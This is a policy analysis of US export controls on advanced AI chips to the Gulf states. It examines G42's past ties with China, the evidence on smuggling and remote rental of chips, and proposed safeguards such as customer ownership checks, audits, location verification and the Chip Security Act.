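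The UAE would be a convenient place for smugglers. In its July 2026 Federal Register rule upgrading the country, BIS said illicit buyers might try to exploit the UAE's "highly connected multi-modal logistics network." But this shows only that smugglers have an opportunity there, as they do in other busy ports such as Singapore and Rotterdam.

### G42's ties with China before 2023

The evidence of business ties is much better, and most of it concerns G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs the company and is its controlling shareholder. Fortune reported in December 2023 that Huawei had supplied G42 with servers and other data center equipment. *American National Security for Sale*, a staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, also describes close business relations between G42 and BGI, a Chinese gene-sequencing company. The report is a partisan attack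 on the Trump family's dealings with the UAE, but it cites The New York Times and other news organizations for these claims.

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was previously involved with a company called Pegasus. The Wire China found that Pegasus opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015 with Xiao as its executive director. It is unclear what the subsidiary did. Pegasus signed an agreement with Huawei in 2017.

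In November 2023, The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies were worried about these relationships. Officials warned that G42 might have been a channel for obtaining advanced AI technology and, through donated COVID tests, Americans' genetic information. Xiao said that G42 had always handled data carefully and made sure there was "no leakage of sensitive information" from its data center link in the United States. Fortune (2023) wrote that Xiao said he had not finished reading the Times report.

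Huawei's role as a supplier is the most relevant of these ties, given the risks of connected Chinese hardware, but it is not proof that Huawei gained access to any of G42's systems. G42 also had none of the Blackwell chips that now concern Washington, because Commerce did not approve those exports until 2025.

### How complete was the break?

Within weeks of the Times report, G42 announced it was cutting ties with its Chinese suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides", Xiao told the Financial Times. Fortune described the new policy as phasing out hardware purchases from Huawei, which would not by itself require G42 to remove equipment it already had.

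Powers (2026) writes in *Nvidia in the Gulf* that secret talks with the Commerce Department persuaded G42 to sell its investments in Chinese technology companies and remove Huawei chips from its AI data centers. Microsoft agreed to a $1.5 billion deal with G42 in April 2024. Two months later, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the partnership a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei, according to Fortune (2024). Chhabra presumably had intelligence that journalists lacked, but he was also defending a deal on which Microsoft had closely consulted his administration.

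G42's holdings in ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm also associated with Sheikh Tahnoon. Powers therefore calls G42's break with China "only partial". The Senate Banking Democrats go further and suggest that G42 was trying to obscure its ties to Beijing.

The transfer weakens G42's claim to have made a clean break, since the investment stayed within the same circle of Emirati owners. But it is poor evidence of access to chips, because an Emirati investor's stake in ByteDance does not give ByteDance any right to use G42's data centers. The investor's interest in ByteDance's success might make Emirati officials more willing to rent computing power to the company, but that is an inference about motive.

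The break also covered only one group of companies. Powers notes that the UAE kept working with China on 5G networks, drones and military technology. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, advises American officials to ask what the Emirati government is doing to separate other technology companies from China. This question matters less for G42's chip purchases than for Emirati companies that might later apply to join BIS's list of approved recipients.

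### Intelligence reports about technology transfers

The most serious allegation against G42 is that it provided technology to Huawei that China's military used to extend the range of air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times reported this in October 2025, and said that US intelligence agencies had learned of the transfer in 2022. The report, which Middle East Eye summarized, relied on unnamed sources for the link between G42 and Huawei.

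Sources describe this report with different degrees of certainty. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that generally favors a hard line on China, called G42's involvement "unconfirmed" (FDD (2025)). The Senate Democrats' staff report says intelligence officials "reportedly caught" the company providing American technology. The think tank's wording is safer, because neither the intelligence nor any official finding based on it is public.

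If the report is accurate, G42 was willing to pass militarily useful technology to a Chinese company that the United States had already blacklisted. That would be a good reason to distrust G42's assurances. But the alleged transfer happened before the 2023 break and did not involve renting or diverting AI chips. The Biden administration would also have known about the intelligence when it supported the Microsoft deal in 2024. Its officials may have believed G42 had changed or considered the intelligence too weak to block the deal.

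In November 2025, Middle East Eye reported another US assessment, that the UAE had hosted Chinese military personnel at one of its bases. A former senior official told the outlet that he did not think the UAE would be "loyal to the US" but that the Saudis "might be a little better". This is evidence about the two governments' general relations with Beijing, but it has little bearing on who can log in to a server in Abu Dhabi.

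### What G42 says about its safeguards

G42's most detailed public defense concerns its buildings. The company says it can provide "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse", according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Semafor describes these safeguards:

- G42 built its UAE data centers entirely with hardware from Western countries, to avoid a Chinese backdoor.
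- It keeps the computing systems physically separate from security cameras and cooling equipment, which attackers might otherwise use to reach the servers.
- It screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not allow Chinese nationals to work at the sites.
- It monitors activity inside the data centers and can detect changes in computing use that might indicate a customer is training a very large AI model.

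If G42 applies these measures consistently, they address several of the routes that concern Dent, especially Chinese contractors and connected Chinese hardware. They are stricter here than the November 2026 rule, which sets no general standard for either. They are less complete on customers, because monitoring can detect the training of a large model but cannot establish who owns the company doing it.

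The claim about Western hardware is also hard to reconcile with Huawei's earlier role as a supplier, though G42 may have built new facilities for its American chips or replaced the older equipment. An outside inspection could settle this quickly, but no independent audit of the sites is public. Commerce approved G42's purchase of Blackwell chips the month after Semafor's report, so the security measures may have satisfied the department, but it has not published what it checked.

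In February 2026, G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" a stronger assurance framework for American chips (The National, 2026). The announcement describes planned controls, so it does not show which controls were already in place. The Senate Democrats object that G42 could end up setting the standards for its own purchases.

G42's ownership may also change. According to Just Security, the UAE has reportedly promised that the company will be majority American-owned, which would require Sheikh Tahnoon and the other current owners to sell a majority stake. The public evidence does not show a sale that large. In July 2026, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors.

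American owners would face more pressure from Washington and could demand better records. But owning a majority of the shares does not always give control, particularly if the remaining owners have special voting rights. A sale also would not reveal who G42's customers are.

### Saudi Arabia

Less is known about Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company. To get its chip licenses, it may have promised Commerce that it would avoid Chinese suppliers. Without seeing the license conditions, outsiders cannot tell whether such a promise exists, or whether it covers only hardware or also software, contractors and customers.

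Most of Humain's partners are American. At the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh in September 2026, Humain said its AI infrastructure was operational and announced several deals, which The Washington Institute lists. AMD and Cisco would help it build one gigawatt of AI infrastructure by 2030, and Amazon would set up a 50-megawatt AI zone. A 250-megawatt data center with the American company Together AI would serve customers around the world.

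Having an American partner in the Together AI project does not rule out Chinese access to Humain's computing power. If the data center sells computing power worldwide, some potential customers will be Chinese or have Chinese owners. An American partner has strong reasons to obey BIS, but it would face the same difficulty in finding out who is behind a customer.

Other deals from the same week involved Chinese companies. The Saudi telecom company Mobily agreed to build physical cloud infrastructure with BytePlus, ByteDance's business technology arm. Tencent Cloud won a contract in finance, and the computer maker Lenovo agreed to produce laptops. The Washington Institute attributes these deals, along with an Arabic-language AI model based on a Chinese platform, to "other Saudi companies". But the news report it links to for the model identifies Humain as the developer and the Chinese company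 MiniMax as the platform's owner.

The Week reported that Chinese technology companies have been building up their presence in the Gulf's digital infrastructure for nearly a decade, and that China has particular leverage in smart city projects such as Saudi Arabia's NEOM. The companies' infrastructure in Qatar and Bahrain has no publicly known connection to advanced American chips.

In most of these deals, technology or services flow from China to Saudi Arabia. A Lenovo laptop factory, for example, has almost no bearing on Chinese access to American chips. That access would require Saudi Arabia to provide something to China, such as Humain renting servers to MiniMax or letting MiniMax's engineers use them for a joint project. No public evidence shows that this has happened.

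The Mobily deal is more important. It is unclear which chips Mobily and BytePlus plan to use, and they could choose Chinese ones. If they used advanced American chips, BytePlus could gain computing power by operating a cloud on hardware owned by a Saudi company. Suppliers would need a license to ship those chips to Mobily in any case, and the November rule would also cover BytePlus's access above 12 million TPP.

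### What can the absence of a public case show?

The absence of a known Gulf case is stronger evidence against smuggling than against remote access. Smuggling is a crime, and it leaves evidence such as shipping records, missing servers and sometimes incriminating messages. Renting chips to Chinese companies was generally lawful before November 2026, so prosecutors and BIS would have had no reason to bring cases against operators that did it openly. Many Chinese companies could therefore have rented chips in Abu Dhabi without appearing in court records.

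American prosecutions also tend to reveal schemes with participants in the United States. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from November 2025, describes charges against four people living in the United States over an alleged conspiracy to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. That December, the department announced the arrests of two men in Virginia and New York in another case. They allegedly worked with a logistics company in Hong Kong, and one allegedly used straw purchasers, people who buy goods for a hidden customer.

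Investigators can arrest suspected smugglers in the United States and obtain their messages. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes court records that quote alleged smugglers' private texts. The FBI would have a much harder time collecting this kind of evidence if an Emirati reseller sold chips to a buyer in Hong Kong without involving anyone in the United States.

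There are few good statistics on chip smuggling. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that existing laws make detailed data difficult to collect. Most public knowledge comes from reporters, prosecutors and researchers who chose particular places to investigate. Reporters have concentrated on Southeast Asia, so some of the difference in evidence between that region and the Gulf may come from where people looked.

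Humain received its first known Blackwell chips in December 2025, and G42 had only an initial batch by July 2026. Megaspeed began importing Nvidia hardware in 2022, but Commerce did not start examining the company until 2024. With a similar delay, a Gulf company that started misusing its Blackwell chips in early 2026 might not attract public attention until 2028.

A large smuggling operation through G42 before 2026 seems unlikely. Many journalists and members of Congress have examined the company since 2023, and none has reported a diverted shipment, which they would have publicized if they had found one. This reasoning is weaker for small Emirati traders, whom hardly anyone has studied, and for recent rentals.

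### The better-documented routes through Asia

The best public data on the Asian routes come from a study C4ADS published on September 9, 2026. C4ADS combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records. It identified two routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China, and treated Megaspeed's opaque ownership as a third.

C4ADS examined procurement contracts of Chinese universities and research institutions from July 1, 2025, to January 15, 2026, and found that they bought at least 56 restricted chips worth about $1.7 million. The chips were often part of large orders containing many other products, according to its July fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). For example, a state-owned research institute bought four Nvidia A100s for a communications platform from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia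 distributor.

The contracts show who bought the chips, but not how each one got to China. The US has restricted the A100 only since October 2022, so a reseller could have imported some legally before then and sold them years later. The shipping data are more direct evidence of diversion. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

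These are small numbers. The university contracts work out to roughly $30,000 per chip, and at that price the 50 shipments would contain about 440 chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025. The roughly 500 chips in the C4ADS data are less than 0.2% of even the low end of that range, although the two counts do not measure exactly the same thing.

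C4ADS says that its findings "almost certainly understate" the problem. Epoch AI reached its much larger figure with simulations based on indictments and investigative reporting. Its evidence includes a case in which prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on to China. Epoch AI's estimate has a wide range because its reliability depends on those allegations and on assumptions about undiscovered smuggling.

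Neither method was well suited to finding a Gulf route. A shipment from Dubai to Hong Kong would not normally appear in Southeast Asian trade data. If its chips reached a Chinese university, the contract would probably name the local reseller and not mention Dubai. Epoch AI's evidence would also contain nothing specific about a scheme that had not led to an indictment or news report.

Remote access is also better documented in Asia than in the Gulf. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips through an Indonesian company, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation recounted in 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The chips were in 32 GB200 racks of 72 chips each. At a TPP of 40,000 per chip, they total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold in the November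 rule. The arrangement was apparently legal at the time.

The clearest difference between the two regions is that nobody has published a comparable example from the Gulf that names the Chinese tenant and the operator and gives the number of chips.

### Does this justify leaving the Gulf off the five-country list?

The comparison supports BIS's decision to treat Southeast Asia as the more urgent problem. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia all appear in criminal cases or detailed reports about Chinese access, and until November exporters could send chips to most buyers there without a license. No such cases or reports exist for Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain or Oman.

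The BIS list only partly matches the public evidence, though. Of the three transit countries in the C4ADS shipping data, Malaysia is on the list but Vietnam and India are not. Exporters had needed licenses since 2023 for 45 countries, including Vietnam but not India. Brazil is on the list although C4ADS found no shipments through it. BIS may have had classified information about Brazil or expected smugglers to move there.

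Listing the Gulf states would change little outside the UAE, because exporters already need a license for every buyer in the other five states. In the UAE, a listing without exceptions for approved recipients would mainly affect G42, Core42 and Emirati government agencies, because the five-country license requirement does not apply to American companies.

The lack of Gulf cases is a poor argument for letting G42 import chips without a license. That record comes almost entirely from a period when BIS reviewed each shipment to G42 and could attach conditions, so it could just as well show that licensing worked. The July 2026 rule ended that review.

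G42 also differs from the obscure resellers in most smuggling cases. Its owners and main sites are known, it depends on American suppliers, and it could lose its approval in April 2027. It would take a large risk by shipping Blackwell chips to China. Renting several hundred of them to a customer with hidden Chinese owners would be much harder to detect, and G42 could plausibly say it had not known who the owners were.

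## What fixes are proposed, and what would they close?

Checks on who owns each customer, backed by records of computing use and outside audits, would do the most to stop Chinese companies from secretly renting American chips in the Gulf. The best-known bill in Congress would instead track chips' locations, which helps against smuggling but not renting. In the UAE, Washington also needs a way to impose such measures, because in July 2026 it stopped requiring licenses for the largest buyers.

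### What the Washington Institute has recommended

In her November 2026 article, Dent called for oversight of everyone who can use the chips' computing power, with safeguards that outsiders can verify. She pointed out that Washington designed its export controls for trade in physical goods, which helps explain why BIS has few tools for such oversight.

Her earlier papers for the Institute propose specific tools, though they predate the November rule and so do not respond to it. In November 2024, Dent and Rumley (2024), in *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*, compared four policies, from the most permissive to the most restrictive:

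- Remove the controls on advanced chips.
- Require a license but presume approval, in return for the buyer's promises.
- Require a license and presume denial unless the buyer meets security standards, which Washington would keep checking. A cap on the number of chips could go with this.
- Ban sales to the region.

They preferred a presumption of denial, as long as the buyer's government accepts oversight. A presumption of approval would give Washington promises it couldn't enforce, and a ban would almost certainly send Gulf buyers to China. US policy toward G42 is now close to the permissive end of this range, at least until G42's approval expires in April 2027.

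In the same paper, Dent and Rumley proposed a "known entity" list of companies that could skip licensing if they met American security standards. BIS's July 2026 list of approved recipients in the UAE looks a lot like this. But Dent and Rumley wanted companies to be continuously vetted against those standards, while BIS stressed the condition that G42 become an American company.

In December 2025, a month after Commerce approved the first large Gulf sales, Dent and Ross called for rules based on who can use a chip instead of where it is (*Closing the Regulatory Gap in Trump's Middle East Strategy*, 2025). They wanted Commerce to define when a customer has access to computing power and to require "secure, auditable systems" in jointly developed data centers. They also wanted standards for dividing a cluster among tenants, and rules on transferring the software tools and smaller models that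 help developers build large ones. BIS has since partly defined access by setting a threshold of 12 million TPP. The public parts of the November rule do little about the other proposals.

Dent and Ross also proposed a new track within the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the Treasury-led body that screens foreign investments for security risks. CFIUS reviews deals one at a time, so it can miss the influence a Gulf sovereign wealth fund builds through many small stakes. The new track would assess those stakes together and require investors to disclose how they use data and what access they have to AI models. This might reveal that a Gulf investor had gained access to an American company's models, but not who rents servers in Riyadh.

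In a September 2026 paper for the Washington Institute, Dent recommended that the United States offer Saudi Arabia access to advanced technology in phases, as it had with the UAE. Each expansion would depend on end-use monitoring, cybersecurity requirements and "enforceable limitations on Chinese access". She also wanted Saudi Arabia and the UAE to adopt common standards for cybersecurity, export controls and cloud services, which would make it harder for a customer turned away by one country to find a laxer provider in the other.

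A diplomatic forum for this may already exist. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that Israel, the UAE and Qatar are deepening AI cooperation with Washington. But an agreement without Saudi Arabia would not settle the rivalry between Riyadh and Abu Dhabi that worries Dent.

Dent viewed the UAE arrangement more favorably in the September paper than in the November article. In September, she described it as a "controlled upgrade based on security requirements" and counted Emirati reassurances among the things Washington received in return. In November, she wrote that G42's past raises questions that "diplomatic assurances cannot resolve". Her later position is better supported, since a Just Security analysis of the July rule found no new Emirati security commitments.

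### Checking who owns a customer

The idea of making cloud companies identify their customers is older than the Gulf deals. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that providers check their customers roughly as banks do.

A Gulf operator would start such a check with the company that signs the contract and trace its shareholders up to the ultimate parent. It would then ask whether the customer is renting for itself or for someone else, and repeat the check when the ownership changes. The November rule already requires something like this, but it gives BIS no way to see the results before something goes wrong.

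BIS could fix that by requiring every operator to name any foreign customer using more than 1 million TPP, or about 28 B200s. BIS could then notice a Chinese developer that split its rentals among several companies to stay below the threshold. No operator could discover this alone, because competitors do not share customer lists.

Commerce would have to write the requirement, most easily as a condition of exporting chips. The main weakness is that customers could give false information. A customer can hide its owner behind a nominee (a person or company that holds shares for someone else), and some countries keep poor public records of ownership.

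### Recording who used the chips

Usage records would show how much computing power each customer actually received. Operators already collect much of this information for billing. To be useful to BIS, the records would have to show which account used which chips and when, and operators would have to keep them long enough for an inspector to read.

Records and ownership checks work much better together. If one account at an Abu Dhabi data center uses 250 B200s and another uses 150, their totals are 9 million and 5.4 million TPP, so both look small. If an ownership check finds that the same Shanghai company is behind both accounts, the combined total is 14.4 million TPP and the operator should have applied for a license.

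An operator could falsify its records to hide a tenant. Security features built into the chips could make this harder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) examines such features and warns that they must suit many different chips and network layouts. It also lists cost, disruption to normal operations and the time needed before large-scale development as important considerations. Chip designers would have to do most of this work, and features that require new hardware would come too late for the Blackwell chips already in the Gulf.

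Even complete operator records identify only the account that rented the chips. If a reseller rents 1,000 chips and sublets 400 to a Chinese developer, the operator's records may attribute all the work to the reseller. To close this gap, operators would need to require resellers to keep the same records and hand them over on request.

The standards Dent and Ross want for dividing clusters would help here too. When an operator separates its tenants properly, each tenant can use only its assigned chips and cannot read another's data. This makes the records more reliable and limits what an intruder can reach from one compromised account. But a legitimate tenant could still share its password.

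### Audits and BIS's inspectors

An outside audit can test whether an operator does what it promises, and there is a precedent in the Gulf. Dent and Rumley, citing Semafor's reporting, write that the UAE prepared for its first Nvidia H100s in 2024 by replacing Chinese hardware, installing military-grade encryption, and hiring US government contractors to inspect the sites' defenses. G42 began receiving the chips only after these steps.

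This is evidence that the UAE will accept inspections when it wants chips badly enough. But the UAE chose and paid the inspectors, who seem to have looked mainly at physical and digital defenses. An inspection before the chips arrived could not have shown who would rent them later.

Commerce could improve on this by approving the auditors itself, assigning them to sites and having them report directly to BIS. The auditors would need to return regularly and compare usage records with contracts and ownership files. An auditor who depends on the operator for future work has a reason to be lenient, so the choice of auditor matters almost as much as the standard.

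BIS could not do all of this with its own employees. In the mid-2020s it had several hundred to cover every controlled product in every country. Its July 2026 notice on the UAE mentions an export control officer stationed there. These officers visit foreign companies to check that goods are where they should be and that their owners use them as declared. They have no police powers abroad and depend on the host government's cooperation.

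One officer could count chips reasonably well. The 35,000 that Commerce approved for G42 would fill about 486 racks of 72 chips each. The planned 5 GW cluster might hold 1.75 million chips in about 24,300 racks, but the officer would not need to visit them all. If 1% of the racks had disappeared, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one missing.

Tenants are much harder to check by sampling. They can change from one day to the next, and a rack looks the same whoever is using it. Investigating the ownership of even 50 large foreign customers would take specialists who can read corporate filings in several languages. BIS would need funding from Congress to hire more of them, or it would have to rely on outside auditors and intelligence agencies.

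### Limiting Chinese equipment and contractors

Washington could bar Chinese companies from supplying network equipment or management software to data centers with advanced American chips, and from maintaining their servers. This would be the most direct way to address the gaps that customer checks leave open. G42 says it already uses only Western hardware and keeps Chinese nationals out. Making these practices a legal condition would let BIS act if the company abandoned them.

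Commerce would probably have to impose the limits through licenses or an agreement with the host government, since its authority to write a general rule about foreign maintenance contractors is doubtful. It would also have to decide how much the ban covers, because a network switch from a European brand may contain Chinese parts and a Western contractor may hire a Chinese subcontractor. A ban on every Chinese component would be nearly impossible to obey. A narrower ban on Chinese equipment and staff that can see customers' data or control the servers would address most of the risk, and auditors could check compliance.

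In 2024, Dent and Rumley suggested going beyond data centers. Washington could require a chip buyer's government to screen Chinese investment in sensitive sectors, or to limit its sovereign wealth funds' links to China. Such conditions would address the concern about companies such as Lunate, which took over G42's ByteDance holdings. But they are only loosely related to who can log in to a server, and a Gulf government could more easily portray them as interference.

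### What location verification shows

Location verification can show that a chip is still roughly where its owner says it is. In one common design, a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which identifies the chip. The time it takes to reply limits how far away it can be, because data travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond:

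**Maximum distance in km ≈ 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2**

If a landmark server in Abu Dhabi receives a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 km away. A reply from Shanghai, more than 6,000 km away, would take at least 60 milliseconds, so the test can rule out a move to China. It is worse at telling neighboring countries apart, because Doha, Manama and part of the Iranian coast are all within 500 km of Abu Dhabi. Faster replies or several landmarks would narrow the area.

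A slow reply proves little, since a busy network also causes delays. A smuggler who managed to extract the secret key could put it in another device near the landmark and have that device answer. A chip without power cannot reply, so a location check could not have distinguished the boxed computers at Megaspeed's sites from missing ones.

Location checks don't reveal who is using a chip. A developer in Shanghai who rents a server in Abu Dhabi sends data and instructions to the operator's system, which passes them to the chip. The chip stays in Abu Dhabi, so it sends the landmark the same signed reply, after the same delay, whoever rents it. The roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips that the Shanghai startup INF Tech used through an Indonesian company would have passed a location check, as long as they were in the data center where they were supposed to be.

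The operator may see the customer's internet address, but this is also weak evidence because the customer can connect through a third country or have an overseas subsidiary do the work. No measurement of a chip can establish who owns the customer.

Location checks would still be useful in the Gulf. They could confirm daily that most of G42's or Humain's chips were in the right country, which would leave inspectors more time to study customers. They would also cover the small Emirati traders whom hardly anyone has investigated, if those traders sold chips with the feature.

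### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location verification for advanced AI chips, make chipmakers report possible diversion, and have Commerce study further safeguards. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the bill, lists these as the bill's main provisions.

Versions of the bill differ in how soon they would require location verification. Senator Tom Cotton's Senate version would give companies 180 days to add it to chips for export, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. It would also require license holders to tell Commerce if a chip was diverted, tampered with, or found somewhere other than its licensed location. An August 2025 text filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) would give Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, and would accept whatever technology was feasible when the law took effect.

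A draft from the previous month allowed more alternatives. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) mentions location checks using a landmark server, on-site audits, and periodic certifications by companies headquartered in the US that they still control their chips. Microsoft could use certification for its own chips in Abu Dhabi, but G42 could not unless it moved its headquarters to the United States.

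By June 2026, Representative Huizenga (2026) of Michigan was proposing an amendment that starts with a study. Commerce would consult other departments and the public on ways to verify whether someone had "illegally diverted or accessed" a chip, and would develop incentives for the industry to adopt those methods. The word "accessed" matters for the Gulf because it could lead Commerce to examine remote use as well as smuggling, but a study alone would not close either gap.

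Chip companies are divided over the bill. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association strongly opposes it and calls the required features "complex, costly, and unproven". The "unproven" objection is weaker now that Nvidia has announced technology that could meet some of the requirements. GeoComply, which signed a letter supporting the bill, sells location verification services and would presumably gain from a mandate.

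Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill that Congress almost always passes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) said that the Senate defense bill might include it, along with two other measures to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

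The outcome was still open in mid-November. On November 17, Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged lawmakers to pass the defense bill without measures he thought would harm the AI chip industry. A similar campaign succeeded a year earlier against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over customers in China. The White House reportedly resisted the act, and negotiators removed it from the 2025 defense bill after it had passed the Senate (The Hill, 2025).

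The Chip Security Act does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new, Democratic-controlled Congress.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act is more relevant to renting because it would give BIS express power over remote access to controlled technology. BIS now has to tie each license to a shipment or transfer of chips, but the Act would let it require a license for the rental itself. Operators would then find it harder to argue that § 744.24 cannot apply to services they were already providing when the rule came out.

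The bill's licensing system would be incomplete until BIS wrote rules stating which customers and services need permission. BIS could keep the threshold of 12 million TPP, lower it, or replace it with a limit on total computing over a year. A yearly limit would also catch long rentals of smaller clusters.

The bill's usefulness in the Gulf depends on where it applies. If it covers only computing power in the United States, as the Institute for Security and Technology's description suggests, it would not cover a data center in Riyadh. A law covering remote access to any item under US export jurisdiction, wherever the item is, would give BIS a much firmer legal basis for regulating rentals in the Gulf.

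The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval. It does not appear to have become law by early December, and it faces the same January deadline as the Chip Security Act. The design of the November rule also suggests that BIS lacked the new power when it wrote the rule. Even with that power, BIS would depend on operators to identify their customers.

### License conditions, and the problem of the UAE

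License conditions are the easiest way to impose most of these measures, because BIS can tailor them to one buyer and make the next shipment depend on compliance. They work well for Saudi Arabia, where every chip sale needs a license. Commerce could license Humain's chips in batches and withhold a batch until auditors had seen the customer files. Dent recommended a similar phased approach in September.

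Conditions can fail if nobody checks compliance or if Commerce is unwilling to stop a shipment. Secrecy makes this worse, because outside researchers cannot tell whether a company has broken a condition they have never seen.

In the UAE, sales to G42 and the other approved recipients don't require a license, so BIS has no license to attach conditions to. It could instead put conditions on the approved status, amending the list so that suppliers may ship to G42 without a license only if G42 reports its large customers, admits auditors and bars Chinese maintenance firms. A similar rule already applies in Malaysia, where suppliers to American companies avoid a license only if they file monthly reports.

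The best opportunity comes in April 2027, when G42's approval expires and BIS could make any renewal conditional. Dent and Rumley argued in 2024 that buyers' need for upgrades and maintenance every few years gives Washington lasting influence. That influence depends on whether Washington is willing to interrupt supplies to a close partner.

Commerce can also set terms if G42 applies to serve a large Chinese tenant under § 744.24, or if a supplier applies to sell chips to MGX. Neither application would cover G42's ordinary purchases. For the eight American companies on the list, whose approval has no expiry date, BIS would have to change the rule or use its authority over US-based companies.

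Congress had no formal role in the July upgrade. In a 2024 paper, Dent and Rumley proposed giving it one modeled on the review of foreign arms sales, in which the administration informally notifies certain committees and hears their objections before a sale goes ahead. For the UAE, such a review would have to cover additions to the approved list as well as individual sales, because a company on the list can buy chips without any further decision by Commerce.

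### Adding a Gulf state to the list of diversion risks

The Commerce Secretary could add a Gulf state to the five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Outside the UAE, this would mainly affect chip designers, who would have fewer ways to show foundries that a product is not an AI chip.

Listing the UAE could bring G42's purchases back under license and let BIS impose conditions again. Commerce would first have to remove G42 from the approved list or override its place there, and explain why a country it had just praised for controlling strategic trade posed an unacceptable risk. Even then, an operator in the UAE could rent 300 B200s to a Chinese tenant unless BIS banned this in the operator's license.

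## What would tighter controls on the Gulf cost?

If American companies sold fewer chips to the Gulf, they would lose some revenue, their partners' money and access to sites with ready electricity. Chinese suppliers probably wouldn't take over the largest Gulf projects, because China cannot yet make enough chips for them. Closer checks on Gulf customers would cause much smaller losses, unless they delayed shipments for long.

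### The case for selling

The fullest case for selling chips to the Gulf is *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (2026) by Mohammed Soliman, who studies technology and geopolitics at the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. Soliman argues that electricity will limit AI more than chips will. By his figures, the world is racing to bring 200 to 300 gigawatts of AI computing online within five years. He says the Gulf states can power new data centers cheaply and quickly, while European grids are already stretched.

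The Gulf states can also pay. Soliman writes in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026) that a single gigawatt costs $30 billion to $50 billion, and that they put up the capital under many of the agreements. American cloud companies, which answer to shareholders every quarter, therefore carry less of the risk.

Soliman's remaining argument is political. He argues that data centers using American chips, cloud software and security rules would spread American standards across the Middle East, South Asia and parts of Africa. He calls this "compute-for-alignment", in which the Gulf gets computing power in return for tying its technology to the United States. He thinks that if Washington refuses, the Gulf states still have "viable routes" to their goals, including a longer and more complicated one through Beijing.

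The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting the full range of American AI technology, and CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes Gulf partners as places to deploy it. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, told a conference in May 2026 that his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging.

Most critics want conditions on the sales, not an end to them. In May 2025, Democratic senators demanded that the Saudi and Emirati deals include safeguards against leaks to China. CSIS also warns that American companies become dependent on data centers in a volatile region, and that the technology can strengthen police surveillance in states that punish dissent severely.

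### How much do the Gulf's energy and money matter?

American companies have trouble building data centers at home. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. It also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that grid constraints could delay about 20% of planned data center projects.

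The Gulf can relieve only a small part of this pressure. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 GW of AI computing, or 3% to 5% of the 200 to 300 GW that Soliman says the world wants. Even that may be optimistic, since his report cites a forecast that total data center capacity in the six Gulf states will reach 3.3 GW by 2030.

Soliman's argument about geography is weaker. A round trip for data between the Gulf and users in South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. The difference matters for a voice assistant, but hardly matters for a model that takes ten seconds to answer, and doesn't matter for training. Data centers in India would be even closer to Indian users.

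The revenue at stake so far is modest too. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 chip at roughly $40,000. At that price, the 70,000 Blackwell chips that Commerce authorized for G42 and Humain in 2025 would bring in $2.8 billion. Nvidia's revenue in the three months to October 2026 was $116 billion, according to *U.S. export controls and Nvidia's leadership transition remain key watchpoints* (Hancock, 2026).

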